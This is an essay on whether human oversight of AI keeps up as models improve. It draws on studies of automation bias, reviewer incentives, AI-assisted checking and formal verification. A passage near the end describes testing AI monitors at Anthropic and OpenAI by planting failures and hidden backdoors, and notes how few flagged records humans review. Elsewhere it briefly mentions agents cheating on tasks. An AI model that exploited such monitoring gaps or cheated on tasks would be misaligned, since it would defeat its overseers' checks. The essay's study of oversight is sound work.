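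Anthropic has also let outside researchers analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. According to The Signal, users set the direction in about three quarters of them rather than handing over the whole task. This is more encouraging than the short experiments, in which most people just asked for answers. People care more about their own work than about fraction problems in an experiment. But someone can direct an AI closely and still leave it all the work they would have learned from.

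### What a better model does to the value of that skill

Better models could make skill at using AI more or less valuable. Suppose that novices succeed in 15 per cent of sessions and experienced users in 30 per cent. A new model that fixed half of each group's failures would raise these rates to 57.5 and 65 per cent, shrinking the gap from 15 points to 7.5. If the model instead doubled each group's success rate, the rates would rise to 30 and 60 per cent, and the gap would grow to 30 points.

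The first kind of improvement is likely when the model needs less help to understand what people want. Careful phrasing mattered a great deal with early chatbots, and much of what people learned about it is probably useless now. The second kind is likely when a better model lets people attempt larger jobs. An agent that can work for a day can spend the whole day on the wrong thing if its user doesn't know what to ask for.

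People also have to keep relearning where the AI is reliable. Yao cites an experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to reach a correct solution. A consultant who learned not to use GPT-4 for such tasks would have been right, but a later model may handle them easily and fail at something else. To know whether experience with AI keeps its value, researchers would have to follow the same users across several models, on tasks of equal difficulty. Anthropic's figures for novices and experienced users cover a single period, so they can't show whether the gap between the two groups is growing.

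## Why checking AI work can get harder as the AI gets better

Somebody usually has to check what AI produces, however skilled people become at using it. The strong version of the co-improvement thesis holds that people's ability to do this keeps pace with the AI. It *keeps pace* if, as the AI improves, reviewers catch at least the same share of its errors without rejecting more good work.

### Catching less and letting less through

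Suppose an AI does 1,000 tasks and a reviewer checks them all. At first the AI gets 10 per cent of them wrong, and she catches 80 per cent of the errors. Then the firm buys a better AI that gets only 1 per cent wrong, but she catches only 40 per cent of its errors:

| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors she catches | 80 | 4 |
| Errors that slip through | 20 | 6 |
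| Share caught | 80% | 40% |

The share has halved, so her oversight skill has not kept pace with the AI. Yet only 6 errors reach the customer instead of 20. The customer is better off unless each remaining error does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as before (20 divided by 6). That could happen if the firm trusts the better AI with more important work.

Her checking now achieves much less, though. She used to find one error per 12 or 13 tasks, and now she finds one per 250. Suppose she also spoils 1 per cent of the AI's good work by changing it. In every 1,000 tasks, she fixed 80 and spoiled 9 with the weaker AI. With the better one she fixes 4 and spoils about 10, so the firm would get better results without her.

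The number of missed errors can also rise again if the firm gives the better AI more work. If it does 10,000 tasks, 60 errors slip through, three times as many as when the weaker AI did 1,000.

### Rarer and subtler errors

Errors get harder to catch simply because they are rarer. Even motivated people can't keep looking closely for something that almost never happens, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

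The errors that remain are probably also harder to see. Suppose 67 of the weaker AI's 100 errors were obvious, and the reviewer caught all of those and 13 of the 33 subtle ones, for a total of 80. If the better AI makes 10 errors, all subtle, and she still catches about 40 per cent of subtle errors, she finds 4. The share she catches has halved, although she is as careful and skilled as before. To keep catching 80 per cent, she would need to be twice as good at finding subtle errors.

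Errors may also become more persuasive if readers mistake a language model's fluency for knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this a plausible concern in medicine but found no study that had tested it directly.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Reviewers may also check a better AI's work less carefully because they trust it more. The economists Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) suggested in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that AI quality and human effort may be substitutes, so that people put in less effort as the AI gets better.

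Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this in the early 2020s with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications solely on the candidate's mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters worked alone. The others got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or practically always. They knew how accurate their AI was and tried it on eight applications before the 32 that counted. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus. These are the results, adjusted for differences between the recruiters:

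| Accuracy of the AI | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI followed it more often than those with the 75 per cent AI and spent about a third less time on each application, so the better AI did reduce effort. The evidence that it also led to worse decisions is weak, though people often cite the experiment as proof. The difference between 74 and 75 per cent could easily be due to chance. The group with the worse AI did better only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

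The averages are probably too imprecise to show what share of the AI's errors recruiters caught. Each recruiter either accepted or rejected a recommendation, so the averages imply that, out of 100 applications, recruiters with the 75 per cent AI rejected nearly all of its 25 wrong recommendations, while those with the 85 per cent AI rejected about 8 of its 15. That would be a steep fall in the share caught, but people who were right only 72 per cent of the time on their own can hardly have spotted nearly every error.

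The 85 per cent AI would have done much better without the recruiters, who ended up near 74 per cent because they rejected about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions gave a higher accuracy figure for the better AI but also praised it more warmly, so the wording may have influenced the recruiters.

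The more experienced recruiters outperformed the less experienced ones when using the worst AI, but did worse than them when using the near-perfect one. They were more inclined to trust their own judgement, which helped only when the AI made many mistakes.

### Radiologists who got wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it does not flag, when one's own judgement would have been right. Some of the clearest evidence comes from radiology. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported on 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, and rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other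 40:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after correct advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. But as Diagnostic Imaging points out, they never read any without advice, so we don't know how many they would have rated correctly on their own. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it used only one simulated AI, so it doesn't show whether they become easier to mislead as the AI improves.

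People can also overlook what an AI fails to flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists typically found 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent when the AI had indicated that nothing was wrong. Eye tracking showed that they also paid less attention to those cases. This weakens oversight, because a reviewer is most useful when her mistakes differ from the AI's.

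More recent studies suggest that experience protects against some kinds of bad advice. In 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examined how doctors responded when an AI wrongly marked a bulging blood vessel on a brain scan. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent with the false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. But each group made only 30 such readings, and it may be easier to dismiss a false alarm than to find a cancer that the AI has missed.

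AI can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

By contrast, Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and, on average, gained nothing from them. They also describe a model in which people who supervise an AI may never learn whether it is better than they are. For example, a reviewer who approves an answer without checking it doesn't find out whether it was wrong.

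### When the AI is better than its reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of older experiments, suggests that the value of a human reviewer depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

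On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same design and equally accurate AI, show the difference:

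| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a reviewer's corrections will start to do more harm than good around the time the AI overtakes her. But this comparison is between different tasks, and it didn't follow people reviewing the same work as the AI improved. Margondai and colleagues add that most of the experiments predate today's leading language models, that many used simple systems, and that their results varied widely. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how people work with AI now.

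Weaker partners can still contribute if they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that combined people and AI models diagnosed more accurately than groups of only people or only AI models, because their errors partly cancelled out. However, the study pooled opinions and did not test oversight. A reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer may no longer have an independent opinion to add.

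### More output than people can read

Reviewers in these experiments could look at every case, but at work AI may produce more than people have time to read. Singh and colleagues report that, as of 2026, about three-quarters of new code at Google is written by AI and approved by engineers, up from about half in late 2025.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes per engineer with AI. It got there in ten months. By then AI was writing about 90 per cent of the changes. Their total number had roughly tripled since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company increasingly left the reviewing to AI:

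| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with human comments rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The code did not get noticeably worse. Developers later undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that such measures miss many defects, including ones that make the code harder to maintain. Nobody knew how many errors the code contained, so we can't tell what share the reviewers caught. If the AI reviewers were good, the company may have lost nothing by relying on them.

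Code from people who run many AI agents at once seems to get the least human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code changes at 224 organisations that publish AI research software. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 points lower for changes with signs of AI, although weighting the data by contributor removed this gap. For people who operated fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent for this group in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

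### The cost of motivating a reviewer

A reviewer with the time and skill to catch errors may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, and Gérard Cachon call the resulting problem the *human-AI contracting paradox*. The more reliable the AI is, the more a firm has to pay people to check it properly, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

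Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking a task at $1, and checking catches 80 per cent of errors. The firm can't see how carefully she checks, so it pays her a bonus for every task that turns out right. If the AI gets 10 per cent of tasks wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 8 percentage points. The bonus has to be at least $12.50 to make checking worth her effort, because 8 per cent of $12.50 is $1. If the AI gets 1 per cent wrong, checking raises the chance by only 0.8 points, and the bonus has to be at least $125.

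The firm spends most of that money rewarding her for work the AI would have got right anyway. Over 1,000 tasks, it spends about $12,000 to prevent 80 errors in the first case, or about $150 each. In the second case, the AI makes a tenth as many errors, and the firm spends about $125,000 to prevent 8 of them. That is about $15,600 each, roughly a hundred times as much as in the first case.

More elaborate bonuses don't remove the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, considered every scheme that pays only for observed accuracy, including spot checks and rewards for a high overall score. They proved that the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort always grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, though it might grow more slowly under some schemes. To solve this, they propose planting errors on purpose.

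Both analyses assume the reviewer weighs pay against effort. Many radiologists would presumably look carefully without a bonus, because they care about their patients. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That may well be true, but it is a claim about behavior, which a model of incentives can't establish.

According to the same summary, a rational firm might respond by delaying the better AI, choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or giving up on review and accepting occasional failures. Giving up on review is often sensible, since it isn't worth spending $15,600 to prevent an error that costs $500. The paradox is a serious problem mainly where errors cost far more, as in medicine or aviation.

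### Mathematics in 2026

Checking has kept up with AI best in mathematics, though people now do only a small part of the checking. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced together with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and computer code, but no paper.

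The code is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Written out in prose, the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish it.

The developers of Lean and of Mathlib, its library of definitions and theorems, confirmed the proof within a day. 科学网's *"AI攻克黎曼猜想"获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes their checks. They first checked that the code's statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where Lean experts and number theorists had reviewed it. Dozens of people then ran the code independently and got identical proof files. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved this statement rather than a slightly different one. Finally, the developers ran the proof through several independently written checkers, in case Lean's own checker had a bug.

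Lean rejects an invalid step whether a student or the best AI wrote it, so the share of logical errors it catches doesn't fall as AI improves, and reviewers don't have to stay alert through 17 million lines. People still have to check that the statement being proved means what they think it means. For example, the developers' confirmation covers the Riemann hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also announced.

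An ordinary written proof has no such protection. A 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without Lean, appeared the day Alpöge published his code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

Mathematicians can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to distil the ideas in Alpöge's proof. The Fields medallist James Maynard also said that mathematicians would need time to understand them. Meanwhile, more results keep arriving. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

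Mathematicians disagree with AI companies about how much this matters. In July 2026, Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the field needs to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). In September, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they called solving problems a proxy for the real goal of understanding and said that the companies' race to solve famous problems harms mathematics.

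Understanding matters for oversight too. Someone who only knows that a proof is correct can't tell whether its method would work elsewhere, or whether the AI has passed over a simpler and more useful argument.

Experts can still reach that understanding with some AI proofs. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. One concerns finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. A simple method takes about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. The other set a similar limit of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

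An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. With a million numbers, the first improvement would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, even if the new method added no extra work. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the AI's proof and strengthened its result, which they could hardly have done without understanding it. The same month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) made the argument simpler still. So people were able to understand the AI's work here, and perhaps learned something from it. But few people are as well qualified to understand such a proof. Vassilevska Williams had published on closely related problems since 2009, long before AI could do such work.

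### Where checking is easier than producing

People often respond to worries about overseeing AI by saying that checking work is easier than producing it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 is correct. The multiplication is no harder if a very capable AI found the numbers. If most work were like this, people could check the work of AI far more capable than they are.

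The reply holds when someone can say in advance what a correct answer must satisfy and can easily test for it. Proofs in Lean qualify, and so does some software. If a program has to sort a list, a developer can run it on thousands of lists and check the results without reading the code. But tests only cover what somebody thought of testing, so a program can pass all of them and still contain a security hole.

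The reply fails for the recruiters and radiologists, who could check a recommendation only by doing the task themselves. To check whether an AI has missed a cancer, a radiologist has to read the scan. That takes as much skill as reading it without AI, and the AI's answer may already have influenced her.

Checking sometimes takes longer than doing the work. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 836 people did short tasks either alone or with GPT-4o. One task was to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example. Among people who answered acceptably, those with AI took almost two minutes longer than those without it. They spent much of that time trying to understand the model's long-winded reply. Other people had predicted that AI would save more than two minutes on this task. This was an extreme case, since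 AI did save time on the harder tasks on average.

Legal work often falls between these cases. *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (Schwarcz, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers about complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them, and that junior lawyers struggle most. A junior lawyer can quickly confirm that a case cited in an AI's memo exists and that the memo describes it accurately. But she has to redo the research to find out whether the memo left out a more important case.

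## Conditions under which oversight skill keeps pace

Researchers, firms and regulators have proposed ways to help people keep catching errors as AI improves, and seven are specific enough to state as conditions. None of the supporting experiments followed the same reviewers through several generations of AI, so they show at most that a condition helps with the AI tested.

### Reviewers do some of the work without AI

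Oversight skill keeps pace with AI capability if reviewers regularly do a set share of cases, including hard ones, from start to finish without AI. Where checking an answer takes the same skill as producing it, as in reading scans, this practice maintains the ability to do both.

Singh and colleagues list ways institutions already do this. Some ban AI in certain settings, some require trainees to complete a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access, and some grant access in stages. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

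*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that practice improves checking. In this Google DeepMind study, people recruited online judged whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. Working without AI, they were right 75.1 per cent of the time in the first round and 82.7 per cent in a later one, when the pool had more practice. Practice may not explain the whole gain, because there was no unpractised control group, weaker raters may have dropped out, and some people had used AI help in between.

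As in the model by Singh and colleagues, the cost of having a person handle cases without AI is the output lost on those the AI would have done better. A firm can avoid much of this loss by running the AI on the same cases afterwards and looking into the differences. It then pays mainly for the person's time.

Practicing without AI won't help a reviewer's skill keep pace if the firm gives her only easy cases, which is tempting because they are the safest to do without AI. Practice also doesn't help when a reviewer could spot an error but doesn't look.

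### Reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer

Under this condition, a reviewer has to record her own answer before the software shows her the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) sets out a version in which accountants write down their conclusion, the main evidence for it and how confident they are, from 0 to 100 per cent.

If an overseer records her opinion before seeing the AI's answer, the AI can't influence that opinion. The record also shows later whether she was right at first and the AI led her to change her mind.

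Seeing AI advice first can also hide a reviewer's doubts. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent with it. When money depended on their answers, the figures were 39 and 7 per cent. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer should pass the case to a colleague, but she is unlikely to if the AI's answer has made her feel that she knows.

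*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on AI less when they made their own judgment before seeing its recommendation. It is less clear whether judging first also helps people learn. *Verification Learning Theory* also describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Those who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than those who were told only whether they had been right.

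Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* that students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without AI.

When reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, they use up much of the time that AI would have saved. A firm could lose less time by requiring this step for a random tenth of cases. But reviewers in a hurry may enter a careless guess, and careful ones may stick to a wrong first answer. The accounting paper does not establish which effect is stronger.

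Long tasks are also a problem, because a reviewer can't write her own version of a large program before reviewing the AI's. She can at least write down beforehand what the program should do and where she expects trouble.

### The AI gives hints before answers

Here the AI offers hints, reasons or criticism, but holds back its own answer until the person has tried. This makes the person do the thinking that builds the ability to tell good work from bad.

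The tutor that gave hints in the Turkish mathematics trial prevented a loss of unaided skill but did not produce a gain. In the nutrition experiments, people learned from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. Yao also cites a system that gave students feedback on their work instead of answers and improved their skills more than two other kinds of support did.

Kewenig and colleagues tested a similar idea on 297 knowledge workers, who each wrote two briefs with AI. For the first brief, one group used software that prompted them to specify their goals and divide up the task before it wrote a draft. This group wrote better briefs than the control group. They still did better on the second brief, when everyone used ordinary software, and they gave the AI clearer goals. There was also some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later.

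Everyone had AI for both briefs, so the experiment shows that people became better at using AI, at least within one session. It doesn't show that they became better at working alone or at finding the AI's mistakes.

The people who got the questions rated the AI less helpful and more demanding, even though they did better work with it. A firm that chooses software by user ratings might reject the more useful version. Anyone who finds the hints annoying can also ask another chatbot for the answer.

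### Reviewers soon learn which errors they missed

A reviewer who misses an error often never finds out. A firm can change that by planting errors in the AI's work and telling her soon afterwards which ones she missed.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners see during their normal work. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions.

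Planting errors in some of the tasks a reviewer checks gives her more reason to keep looking, because she finds errors more often. In the earlier example, a better AI made 10 errors in 1,000 tasks and the reviewer caught 4 of them. Suppose the firm adds 40 tasks with planted errors. She would then meet an error about once in 21 tasks instead of once in 100. If that raised the share she catches from 40 to 60 per cent, she would miss 4 real errors instead of 6.

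The firm could also measure her checking more precisely, because 40 planted errors would let it estimate the share she catches to within about 15 percentage points. The margin would be about 30 points if it used only the 10 real errors, even if somebody eventually found them all.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the errors when the rating was four points off, but only 29 per cent when it was two points off. A firm that tests its reviewers with only large planted errors will therefore overestimate their skill.

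The experts also seldom acted on what they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases where the AI's rating was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right. A useful test should therefore count the errors reviewers correct, not only those they notice.

*EduPanel* measured how many errors people catch, but not whether feedback helps them catch more. The nutrition experiments suggest feedback could help, since people learned from a correct explanation they saw after giving their own answer. So a firm should probably explain each missed error instead of just reporting it.

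AI companies have begun to test their automatic monitors in this way. Apollo Research has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people.

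Planting errors in an AI's work for reviewers to find requires someone to invent the errors and remove every one before the work is used, since attackers could exploit a planted backdoor left in the code. The method fails if planted errors look different from the AI's own, because reviewers may then learn to spot only the planted ones. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much reviewers catch in normal work.

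### Reviewers get AI help with checking

An AI can also help reviewers, for instance by criticising the work, finding evidence or arguing for opposing answers. For oversight skill to keep pace, reviewers must then catch more of the errors in the work. Higher overall accuracy is not enough, because reviewers can also raise it by agreeing with the AI more often when it is right.

The most promising recent result comes from one of the smallest studies. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into a research paper based on an AI system's work and gave eight people up to an hour to find them. Four had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the system's full research record and an AI "audit agent" that could answer questions about it. The group with the agent found an average of 3.50 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the group without it.

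Participants received the record and the agent together, so either could explain the difference. People with the agent also reported 19 findings that matched no inserted error, although some of these may have been real problems. They also questioned what the agent told them. When the agent claimed to have found a numerical error, one participant pointed to a figure that contradicted the claim, and the agent withdrew it.

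Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found much less benefit in a far larger study. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as recognising unsafe plans and deceptive AI answers. The researchers combined the judgements in groups of three, by vote. One kind of help showed people up to three possible answers with reasons. The other divided the task into parts and filled in those the AI was confident about. These are the changes in the groups' accuracy compared with no help, in percentage points:

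| Kind of help | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | +7.3 | −16.1 | −0.8 |
| Task divided into parts | +11.5 | −14.4 | +2.0 |

Without help, the groups correctly answered about 37 per cent of the questions that the AI got wrong. With a list of possible answers, that fell to 21 per cent. When a wrong answer ranked first but the list also included the right one, people seldom chose the right one, even though they couldn't see the ranking. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause and effect, so something other than the list may account for part of the drop.

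When the task was divided up, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong, and catching those errors is the reviewer's job. The last column alone makes dividing the task look like a success.

Debate between AI models had a better result the same month. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. People chose between two claims about a scientific or technological development they were unlikely to know, such as mirror life. In one experiment, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended a different claim. In another, a single AI adviser argued for one of the claims, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

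The debate group had more room to improve, since it started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People were still wrong more than four times in ten after the debate. Debate also works less well if one side is a better manipulator. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and fallacies moved judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

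AI help seems to work better when a person can check one definite requirement at a time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people decided whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 6 per cent and cut their review time by more than 25 per cent.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people an AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but brought no clear gain when it was wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who read long, step-by-step records of an agent's actions missed small errors with large effects.

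Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help for people checking facts. The least direct kind, which showed search results and quotations from web pages but no verdict, worked best. On sentences the AI had low confidence in, it raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 per cent, about the same as the 61.5 per cent without help. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than without help on the sentences where the verdict was wrong.

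They then let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the rest to people who had this evidence. The combination was 91.3 per cent accurate, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. So a weaker reviewer can still improve accuracy if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. But Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between human and AI answers on their tasks and gained almost nothing on average.

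The idea of AI critics predates these experiments. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes 2024 work in which critic models caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did. The critics also reported nonexistent bugs, but people working with them did this less often than the critics alone.

### Does the reviewer improve, or only the pair?

Most of these experiments measured assisted performance, so they can't show whether reviewers became better at checking without help. Carro and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking some people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. These people were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing.

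In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Talking to an AI about an item raised their accuracy by about 21 points. But when they judged new items right after using the AI, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

This may have been due to fatigue or short-term reliance on the AI, because accuracy at the start of the sessions fell by only 6.8 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The news items may also have become harder, which the study could not rule out because it had no group that worked without AI throughout. The study found no sign that people learned to recognise fake news, and it is only weak evidence that AI made them worse at it.

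After Jain and colleagues' raters got better at checking without help, search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output with its verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. A firm would need to keep testing whether its reviewers still benefit from the help it gives them.

AI help also takes time to read, and it can miss the same kinds of errors as the AI whose work it checks. Li and colleagues report that current research agents are not good enough at finding where another agent has cheated on a task. If the helper misses such an error and reports no problems, the reviewer may look less carefully than she would have alone.

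### A machine does part of the checking

This condition applies where someone can state exactly what correct work must satisfy and a program can test whether it does. People then have to judge only whether the program checked the right thing, as they would with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Formal verification is the strictest form of software checking. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

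A proof guarantees only the property that was proved. For example, one of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't establish that the programs give correct answers or that they are safe with larger inputs.

People can easily state the wrong requirement. Suppose a program has to sort a list of names, and the only stated requirement is that its output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The reviewer doesn't need to read the proof, but she has to know what the program is for to notice that the output must also contain the same names as the input.

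Ordinary tests are a form of machine checking that takes fewer resources. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with short Python functions that each contained one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years. When bugs broke rules known only to people familiar with the field, AI reviewers found between none and all of them, depending on the bug and the model.

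The experiments compared AI review with tests of required behaviour that the researchers had written specifically to catch the same bugs. The results show that a written rule can catch what an AI reviewer misses, but not how often people would think to write that rule. Deciding on the rules takes much of the effort in machine checking, and nobody can write a complete set for work such as legal advice or diagnosis.

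### People prove their skill where AI is not allowed

The last condition is that reviewers regularly have to pass a supervised test without AI, and that something they care about depends on the result. They then have a reason to use AI in ways that build their skill, and employers can see which reviewers are skilled.

Go tournaments and programming contests already let people practise with AI but require them to compete without it. Yao's results are consistent with such contests separating people who use AI to practise from those who have it do the work for them. Yao also cites an MIT committee's suggestion that students could use AI freely on assignments, as long as the course's main assessment prohibits it.

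STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has new submission rules for 2027. Its committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each author may submit at most five.

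Because authors may still use AI, the video can show that an author understands a result, but not that they could have found it alone. That is reasonable if the aim is to have someone who can answer for the paper. However, an author could rehearse a script written by an AI, and live questions would be harder to prepare for.

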